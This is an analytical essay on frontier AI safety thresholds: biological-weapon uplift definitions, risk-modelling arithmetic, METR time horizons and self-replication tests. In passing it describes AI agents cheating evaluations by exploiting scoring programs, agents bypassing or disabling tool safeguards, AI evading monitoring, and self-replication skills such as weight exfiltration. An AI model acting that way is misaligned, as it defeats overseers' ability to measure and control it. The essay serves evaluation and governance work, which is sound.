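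Anthropic has already changed its own thresholds considerably. CB-1 and CB-2 leave out the radiological and nuclear weapons that the CBRN levels covered. At the upper level, Anthropic changed the attacker it has in mind from a state programme to a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. It then revised CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from an independent service that monitors companies' terms, describes the earlier definition as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the current definition, a model must "functionally substitute" for expertise that only a small number of people have. Anthropic suggests this number might be in the hundreds.

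Anthropic called the revision a clarification. It argued that its past reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That is plausible, but replacing a specialist is harder than assisting a team, so a later model could meet the old definition and still fall short of the new one.

### Who the user is

At the lower level, OpenAI and Anthropic both describe people with little training, but OpenAI specifies a relevant background, whereas Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree. A model that could help biology graduates but not software engineers would easily fit OpenAI's definition, while Anthropic would have to decide whether helping some STEM graduates is enough. Google DeepMind's "low-resourced actor" could even be a trained biologist with no money.

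Most frameworks don't have separate levels for some combinations of expertise and novelty. A model might help an expert to make a known weapon but be too hard for a novice to use. Microsoft gives this capability its own level, Medium, but it falls below OpenAI's High and outside the wording of CB-1. A model might also help a novice to create a new threat. No company in the Forum's comparison has a separate level for that, presumably because such a model would have crossed the other thresholds first.

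### How much help is "significant"

The companies describe the required help with words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of the definitions in the table gives a number. The Forum accepts that developers must therefore use their own judgement, which makes results hard to compare between companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' policies against standards adapted from other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

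A numerical threshold would have to specify whether it measures relative or absolute gains. Suppose that a model raises one group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and another's from 10% to 20%. The first group's chance grows fivefold and the second's only doubles, but the second group's absolute gain is 250 times as large. The overall risk also depends on how many people might try. If 100 groups each gain one percentage point, the expected number of additional successes is one, the same as if two groups each gained 50 points. A company can measure the gain per person in a trial, but it has no good way to count potential attackers.

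OpenAI has also described the severity of the harm in different ways. The framework describes High as helping novices create "known biological or chemical threats". *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety documentation for a 2025 product, describes it as helping a novice "create severe biological harm". The second description is narrower, because a known biological threat could be fairly minor. Evaluators would need to know which one to apply before deciding what counts as significant help.

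### The baseline

OpenAI compares the help at its High level with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For CBRN-3, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline and assumed that the attackers also had funding and up to a year. The baseline for CB-2 is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023, so it already includes some AI help. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools.

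A baseline that moves forward each year allows risk creep, in which small additions build up unnoticed from one release to the next. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes less informative over time, because eventually almost any new model will exceed a 2021 baseline, including one that adds nothing to what people can already get from a free competitor. The Forum regards the choice as an open question.

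A fixed baseline shows how far overall access to dangerous help has grown, which governments need to know when they plan defences, while a current one shows what a particular release would add. But if companies rely only on the current baseline, each can point to the others' models as a reason to release its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI applies a version of this test earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be "net new" as well as plausible, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

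### From an idea to a release

The definitions cover different stages of making and using a weapon. CBRN-3 listed obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, so significant help with any one stage could have been enough. CB-1 uses "create/obtain and deploy", which seems to require help that carries a user through to the attack. OpenAI's High level stops at creation. CB-2 lists the most stages, including design, validation, formulation and dissemination where relevant.

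A definition that covers more stages comes closer to the actual harm, but it is harder to show that a model meets it. Covering fewer stages gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, the Forum recommends using the common threshold mainly to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards. Amazon and Meta partly address the gap between knowing how to make a weapon and being able to make one by using the words "reliably" and "consistently". Someone who succeeds once in twenty attempts would not meet that standard but could still be dangerous.

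No single evaluation is likely to settle the question, so the Forum advises developers to test which obstacles a model might remove. It names five abilities as signs that a model may be near the novice threshold: developing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design, helping with release, and doing biological research autonomously. The Forum wants developers to consider these together, since it isn't clear which combination would be enough.

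### Specialised biological tools

Besides a general-purpose model, an attacker may use AI tools built for narrower scientific work, such as predicting the effects of genetic changes or designing biological molecules. Using these tools usually requires expertise in both biology and computing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) considers what happens when an AI agent chooses the tools, runs them and interprets the results for a user.

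The agent could give people with less training access to existing abilities without advancing the science. It could also help experts design things that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already perform initial tasks in choosing and operating such tools. If agents get much better at this, the two standard levels will be harder to tell apart, because a non-expert might use an agent to adapt tools for work that once required a specialist.

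Companies mostly define their thresholds for a "model" or "AI systems" without specifying which outside tools are included. OpenAI's Critical level is an exception, since it includes a model connected to "tools and equipment". The Forum wants developers to assess a model together with the tools an attacker would have. A model could cross a threshold after its release if someone else publishes a better tool. The Forum notes, based on recent experiments, that safeguards built into individual tools may not help much because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

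However, it would be unfair to blame a model for what its user could do with the tools alone. A trial could separate the model's contribution from that of the tools by giving both groups the tools but only one group the model. The difference between the groups would show how much the model adds, which a developer needs to know to judge its own product. The performance of the group with both would show how dangerous the combination is, which is the danger society has to defend itself against.

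### One model under two frameworks

A hypothetical team of four biologists with recent doctorates and several million dollars wants to create a dangerous new agent. They would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, but with the help of a new model they could develop it themselves. The agent is not contagious, though, and the model is of little use for deploying it, so they would still need a specialist for that stage.

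OpenAI would probably have to classify this model as Critical, because the team members are experts and the model has enabled them to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The definition doesn't require the agent to be contagious, or the model to help with deployment. OpenAI would therefore need safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

Anthropic would have two separate reasons to place the model below CB-2. The team has not replaced the specialist for the whole task, and an agent that does not spread is unlikely to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19. If the model had already reached CB-1, Anthropic would keep that level's protections but would not need to add any for CB-2.

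If the agent were contagious and the team no longer needed a specialist at any stage, the model would meet both definitions. So OpenAI's upper threshold is easier to reach in this example. At the lower level, OpenAI's threshold can be the harder one to reach. A model that helped novices obtain and deploy an existing weapon, without making one, would fit the wording of CB-1 but not of OpenAI's High, which refers only to creating a threat.

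### Warning levels between the thresholds

Replacing a world-leading specialist requires much more capability than helping a novice with a known weapon. One proposal would keep these two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, each triggered when a model removes a particular bottleneck.

The proposal responds to an imbalance in the evidence. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could take a team all the way to a new weapon. Evaluators would need to show that it can help with nearly every stage to conclude that it has crossed the upper threshold, but they can conclude that it has not by pointing to just one stage where its help seems inadequate. Even honest evaluators will therefore tend towards "not crossed". The judgement can also depend on very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this model is unlikely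 to have reached CB-2, but estimates that the expert evaluations behind the decision may have involved fewer than ten people.

Developers already act before a threshold is clearly crossed. OpenAI, for example, treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Under the proposal, developers would commit to such steps in advance and tie them to measurable results. These might include how much faster people complete a harmless stand-in task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct them. In a hypothetical case, a company might promise closer monitoring if the model halved the time, and tighter access if experts also had to correct fewer than one step in ten. The company would then have to justify doing nothing after a worrying result, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

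The main argument for keeping only the large thresholds is that extra levels are pointless if they don't change what a company does. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that these levels could seem to serve no purpose, since any decent model would reach at least Medium and OpenAI could still release it. But it describes the change as a loss, because the levels had helped readers compare models and ask how dangerous Medium really was.

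Another objection is that a company that committed to a set of bottleneck tests could be stuck with outdated ones. Anthropic stopped using fixed tests to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold because they could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and its best tests changed often. It later decided, in 2025, not to define each further level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

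Single bottlenecks are also difficult to interpret on their own. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, which gives the attacker about a 3% chance overall. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed raises the overall chance to only about 6%, while a model that raises every stage to 80% brings it to about 33%. A warning level based on a single bottleneck could be reached in the first case but not in the second, more dangerous one. Developers could reduce this problem by measuring performance across linked tasks as well as on individual ones.

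These objections are good reasons to keep the levels few and to revise the tests openly, but they don't remove the imbalance in the evidence at the upper threshold. An intermediate level would be worth having if it required the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't have to, such as get an outside review or restrict access to the model's most sensitive biological abilities. OpenAI's Medium level did not prevent a release, so it is a poor guide to how a level with such a requirement would work.

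## Where should a threshold be set?

None of the companies' biological definitions gives a number for how much help is too much. In principle, a developer could calculate one from the amount of harm it would tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the procedure. A regulator or company first sets a limit on the harm (a risk threshold). Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to the harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

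Koessler and her co-authors want the result to inform the capability threshold but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model, or society may have improved its defences.

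### From a limit on deaths to a limit on uplift

For a biological threshold, a very simple risk model needs only four factors:

added expected deaths a year = attempts a year × baseline chance of success × (uplift factor − 1) × deaths per success

The uplift factor is the attacker's chance of success with the AI divided by the chance without it, so a factor of 2 means the AI doubles the chance.

In this invented example, one group a year attempts an attack, which has a 1% chance of success without AI and kills one million people if it succeeds. Expected deaths without AI are then 10,000 a year, although nearly all years would have no deaths. If a regulator lets AI add at most 1,000 expected deaths a year, the uplift factor can be no higher than 1.1. If the baseline chance of success is 0.1% instead, expected deaths without AI are 1,000 a year, and the same limit allows a factor of 2.

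| Baseline chance of success (invented) | Expected deaths a year without AI | Highest uplift factor allowed | Chance of success at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 | 0.11% |

Suppose evaluators find that a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. The model is over the limit in the first row and under it in the other two. More testing could narrow the estimate to between 1.4 and 1.6, but that wouldn't change any of these results. To tell whether the model is over the limit, the evaluators need to know the baseline, which no test of the model can supply.

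In every row the model may add the same 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. A rise that small is almost impossible to detect, so measuring it directly isn't a practical alternative to using the ratio. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to tell a 1.1% success rate from a 1% one. Evaluators instead measure gains on easier stand-in tasks, but those gains don't translate directly into gains in a real attack.

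Developers are also badly placed to estimate the baseline. Koessler and her co-authors point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about how many people might attack and what resources they have.

A limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year would be generous. In the industries and countries that Koessler and her co-authors looked at, the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Even the highest of these probabilities equals only 0.001 expected deaths a year. With that limit, the highest uplift factor allowed in the first row of the table would be 1.0000001, which in practice means no help at all. But such limits often cover one kind of installation or activity, such as a road tunnel, and a general-purpose AI model may bring much larger benefits.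 Koessler and her co-authors therefore think that AI's costs and benefits may need to be weighed systematically, which few regulators have attempted for anything.

### Estimates with real inputs

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the expected deaths from attempts by individuals or very small groups to cause an epidemic. The estimate rises from a baseline of about 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000 if AI has no safeguards and crosses two thresholds, one for coaching people in laboratory work and one for helping them plan. Meeting the first threshold would require a controlled trial showing that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points.

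In Righetti's central estimate, AI adds 12,000 deaths, so a regulator with the hypothetical limit of 1,000 would need a much stricter threshold than his. But his 90% range for the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths. The same sevenfold increase would add fewer than 900 deaths at the bottom of that range, which is within the limit, and 210,000 at the top. The top of the baseline range is about 240 times the bottom, a much larger difference than the sevenfold increase from AI.

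Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 2,000 deaths before and 8,000 after. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers were filling in Righetti's model and had no more past attacks to learn from than he did.

Righetti also considers that more people may attempt an attack if they think it will work, an effect the four-factor formula leaves out. In the second row of the table, doubling either the chance of success or the number of attempts adds 1,000 expected deaths, and doubling both adds 3,000. An uplift trial would detect only the higher chance of success, since its participants have agreed to take part and their motives don't depend on the model.

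*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method. Analysts choose scenarios that represent the wider danger and break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at every step and the damage done. They estimate what these factors would be without AI, then pick indicators such as benchmark scores. Experts estimate how a given score would change each factor, giving ranges instead of single figures, and a computer samples from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes. A developer could then make a claim such as "a model that scores above this level will, with 90% confidence, raise expected damage above $1 billion a year".

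One advantage of such a claim is that analysts can check it against what happens. If the model predicts ten times as much damage and damage doesn't rise, they know they have something to fix. This works for cybercrime, where Murray and colleagues have tested their method most, because there are many attacks every year. Pandemic attacks are too rare for the check to work well. Most decades would pass without a successful attack whether the chance of one was 1% or 0.1% a year, so a decade without one would do little to show which estimate was right.

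Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For biology, they found the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor". For cyberattacks, they calculated damage figures from their own illustrative assumptions but chose not to base their proposed threshold on them. The lowest level of that threshold is reached when a model first completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which no model had done before 2026.

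People can set a threshold at a visible change in ability without first agreeing on a harm estimate, but nobody has shown that harm becomes intolerable at that point. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, though, a single lucky success still meets this requirement, however many runs there are.

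### Why takeover resists this method

The uplift formula can't be used for AI takeover because it multiplies a baseline chance of success. Without AI that chance is zero, so the formula gives zero however capable the model is. Koessler et al. therefore class rogue AI as a new risk, for which a developer has to estimate the total probability rather than an increase.

There are no past cases from which to estimate the number of AI takeover attempts a year. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk. The lack of AI takeovers so far is much less reassuring, because the systems that might attempt one would be more capable than any that have existed. "Attempts a year" is also hard to interpret when the attacker is software, because the number could depend on how many copies are running, what they have access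 to, and whether training has given them a reason to try.

Risk models usually assume a fixed route to harm and multiply the probabilities of completing each step. They are of little use if an autonomous system finds routes that humans overlook, as Barnett and Thiergart warned. An AI might also learn how its developers monitor it, and a safeguard that caught 99% of bad behaviour in last year's model could then catch much less in this year's.

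Some abilities matter only in combination. Murray and colleagues give this as a general reason for building risk models, and it is a particular problem for takeover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI must both stay hidden and gain resources to take over, and that it has an independent 1% chance of doing each. Its overall chance is then 0.01%. If its chance of staying hidden rises to 50%, the overall chance is still only 0.5%, but if its chance of gaining resources also rises to 50%, the overall chance becomes 25%. The safe level of stealth therefore depends on how good the AI is at gaining resources, so a developer that sets a separate threshold for each ability will get at least one of them wrong for some models.

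For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as the basis for a threshold because such research could worsen many dangers and isn't tied to one route to harm. They would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. This avoids having to invent a probability of catastrophe, but someone still has to judge how much acceleration is too much.

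Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control. Until someone makes it work for that risk, takeover thresholds will depend on experts' views about which abilities would be alarming, as with METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up in research. Experts can give reasons for choosing one level over another, so these thresholds aren't arbitrary, but no developer can claim that its takeover threshold keeps the risk below a stated figure.

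### What the law provides

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm starts much higher, at tens of thousands of deaths. A pandemic or a violent takeover would exceed the laws' threshold many times over, so both count as catastrophic, but the threshold is little help in deciding how capable a model has to be before it poses these dangers.

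To derive a threshold from the statute, a developer would also have to choose a probability itself. An incident that kills 50 people amounts to five expected deaths a year if it happens once every ten years, but 0.005 if it happens once every 10,000 years.

California's damage figure also applies to a single incident, whereas risk models usually produce annual totals. A thousand frauds in a year, each costing slightly over $1 million, would total more than $1 billion without any of them being a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the comparison between their annual cyber estimates and the statutory figure as only a rough guide.

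The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats four dangers as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It requires signatories to set risk tiers but lets them define the tiers themselves. California instead supplies a scale of harm. In both places, companies work out how the tiers relate to the scale of harm.

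Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit on risk, but warn that a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. As one safeguard, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to push the overall estimate down.

### The dispute over marginal risk

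The worked example used marginal risk, counting only the deaths that AI adds. Koessler and her colleagues think this is usually right where AI worsens an existing danger, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms. They are less sure which baseline to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists human performance and the company's own previous model among the baselines in use, in addition to fixed dates and rivals' models.

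There is a good case for comparing a model with what is already available. If attackers can get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one deprives ordinary users of its benefits without protecting anyone. Holding a developer responsible for the whole risk would also mean blaming it for things it can't change. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers adopt similar ones. Other industries use comparable tests. For example, European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

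Regulators can observe the accident record of existing railways and decide whether it is acceptable, but nobody has made that judgement about the combined risk from today's AI models. This weakens the transport comparison, because a new model could be no worse than its rivals and still be too dangerous.

Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, which the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. In the first row of the table, suppose that ten successive releases each raise the attackers' chance of success by 5% over the previous level. The first adds 500 expected deaths a year and the tenth adds about 780, so each release stays under the limit of 1,000 when compared with the one before it. Together, they raise expected deaths from 10,000 to about 16,300 a year. If every release were instead compared with the original baseline, the second would already exceed the limit.

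Companies can also cause this problem by anticipating each other. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference because the other's is coming anyway. Both releases then count as harmless, even though attackers gain an ability they would not have had if both companies had held back. Koessler and her co-authors also worry that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

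Marginal risk is a fair measure of what one release changes, but limiting it isn't enough, because how many people could die depends on the total risk. A limit on the total needs a fixed baseline and someone to add up every company's contribution. A single developer can't calculate that total, and can't reasonably be expected to stop alone when it gets too high. The limit therefore has to come from a regulator, or from an agreement between companies that outsiders can check.

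### Is capability the wrong thing to limit?

Some critics, notably the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think capability is the wrong thing to measure. They argue that harm depends more on how people deploy AI, and on society's defences, than on what a model can do.

The formula gives this view some support, because capability affects only part of it. In the first row of the table, a model with an uplift factor of 1.2 adds 2,000 expected deaths and exceeds the limit. If faster detection and better vaccines cut the deaths from a successful attack from one million to 400,000, the same model adds only 800 and stays within the limit. Those defences would also help against natural pandemics and against attackers who use another company's model or no model. A capability threshold restrains only the companies that adopt it, and the ability eventually spreads to others.

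A threshold based only on capability leaves out access, which also makes a large difference. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same model may be unacceptable if anyone can use it and acceptable if only a few vetted customers can. In their illustrative figures for cyberattacks, a company would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could raise exposure above the level of public access, because anyone with a copy can remove the safety features.

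These points are correct, and they show that a capability threshold can't be a permanent property of a model. It depends on assumptions about defences and access, and should change when they do. But there are still good reasons for developers to use capabilities as the trigger. When a company finishes a new model, the model's abilities have changed and the company can test them, while the world's vaccines and police forces are much the same as they were the month before. If the company publishes the weights and defences turn out to be weaker than it assumed, it can't take the weights back. Building defences can take years, so governments need a warning before the danger arrives, and rising capability is one of the few warnings they are likely to get.

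Most frameworks also take deployment into account, because when a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards and makes a further judgement about release. Critics have a stronger complaint when a company doesn't say which defences its threshold relies on. If a company says its threshold assumes that suppliers screen laboratories' orders, or that a vaccine would be ready within months, outsiders can check the assumption and press for a stricter threshold if it is wrong.

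The argument from defences is harder to apply to takeover, because the strength of the defences depends partly on the capability of the AI they are meant to contain. A vaccine works equally well however clever the person who released the pathogen, but a sufficiently capable AI could look for ways round its monitoring. A developer therefore can't assess the defences without measuring the AI's capability. Deployment still matters a great deal, and Anthropic counts access and reliance towards its sabotage threshold.

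## How is progress toward takeover-level capability measured?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own. It is only indirect evidence about takeover, so evaluators also test some of the skills that self-replication would require. Companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their AI research their own models do.

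### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR wanted to express an AI's ability in units that people understand, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times of its quality testers.

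AI agents then attempt each of the same tasks six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. Before this, METR tries different supporting software on a small separate set of tasks to bring out the model's best performance. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, such as by exploiting the scoring program, and normally count those runs as failures.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

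chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20% of those that take eight hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they have fallen by a factor of 16. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, which means that the odds halve with each doubling (β is about 0.69). The rest of the curve follows:

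| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. METR fits its curve to all the runs at once, and real results are less regular than these. When GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

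A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

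### The series so far

METR's estimates have risen from minutes to many hours in about three years. The first four figures in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Status of the estimate |
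|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before the correction |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After the correction |
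| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | At the limit of the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |

Over the whole period since 2019, the time horizon has doubled about every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Other recent estimates are around four months, or eightfold growth a year. Forecasts based on these rates soon become very different.

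The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single value. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR changed its set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

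Some of the known errors also bias time horizons in opposite directions. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it sets a task's length, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the time horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

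Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the recent doublings represent more progress than some of the earlier ones.

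### The 16-hour ceiling

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The problem was already visible in November 2025, when METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result by any real agent on each task. The result was only about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without some tasks that might have been faulty.

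When an agent solves nearly every task in a test, the results give too little information to locate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose it completes 80% of the longest tasks, which take people eight hours. If its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its 50% time horizon is 32 hours. If they fall by a factor of four instead, it is 16 hours, and if they fall by a factor of only 1.4, it is about 139 hours. Results on the shorter tasks can't show which rate is right, because the agent passes almost all of them.

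Cheating makes these estimates even less certain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes if it had counted cheating runs as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to 270 hours. A few disputed runs on long tasks can change the estimate a lot when there are few other long tasks. The 270-hour estimate is not good evidence that the model could do seven weeks' work, and the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

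Some people have tried to use other scores to estimate time horizons above the ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single number. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete 30–40 hour tasks. That would put them close to METR's 40-hour warning level, but the estimate assumes that the relationship between the index and time horizons observed below the ceiling also holds above it.

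METR updated its measurements in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The longer tasks should let METR measure longer time horizons, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them, which adds to the uncertainty already in the series.

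### How METR's forecast turned out

METR's November 2025 judgement about takeover risk depended on a forecast that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would be no more than 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To make this forecast, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and starting values for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected each combination forward and, for each date, took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. The starting value was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also relied on confidential information from OpenAI about its assumptions, and did not independently verify that information.

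The best results over the following months came from Anthropic, whose models the forecast didn't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March. So at least one company passed METR's worst case for OpenAI before the forecast date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was below that worst case on the strictest scoring, at 11.3 hours, even though METR tested it two months after the forecast date. It was far above the worst case on the other two scoring methods.

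METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime. Scaling up the forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes by the same ratio as GPT-5's time horizon gives about 21 hours, or 17 hours after the largest reduction from the March correction. This adjustment is crude because nobody knows whether the ratio holds for such long tasks, but it means Claude Mythos Preview may not have exceeded the forecast on a like-for-like basis.

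The forecast therefore did reasonably well for OpenAI but would have been a poor upper limit for the whole industry. METR's judgment that both precursors were unlikely below 20 hours has held up better, since its later investigation inside four companies found nothing close to robust independence. However, METR can't yet say whether 20 hours was the right level, because its test became unreliable before models clearly passed that level.

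### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025) to test whether an AI could spread and keep itself running without human help. Its 20 types of task cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the system that holds them, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running for a long time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best of the five models in the original study. It had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of nine of those types. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

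Succeeding once in ten attempts is a generous standard. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This standard is useful as an early warning because it shows when a skill is starting to appear. But an AI that had really escaped might get only one chance to deceive a bank, since a failure could alert its staff.

The institute reports that success rates on its self-replication tests have since risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour, already had many of the skills needed for self-replication, so a model can make progress on these tests long before it approaches METR's 40-hour warning level.

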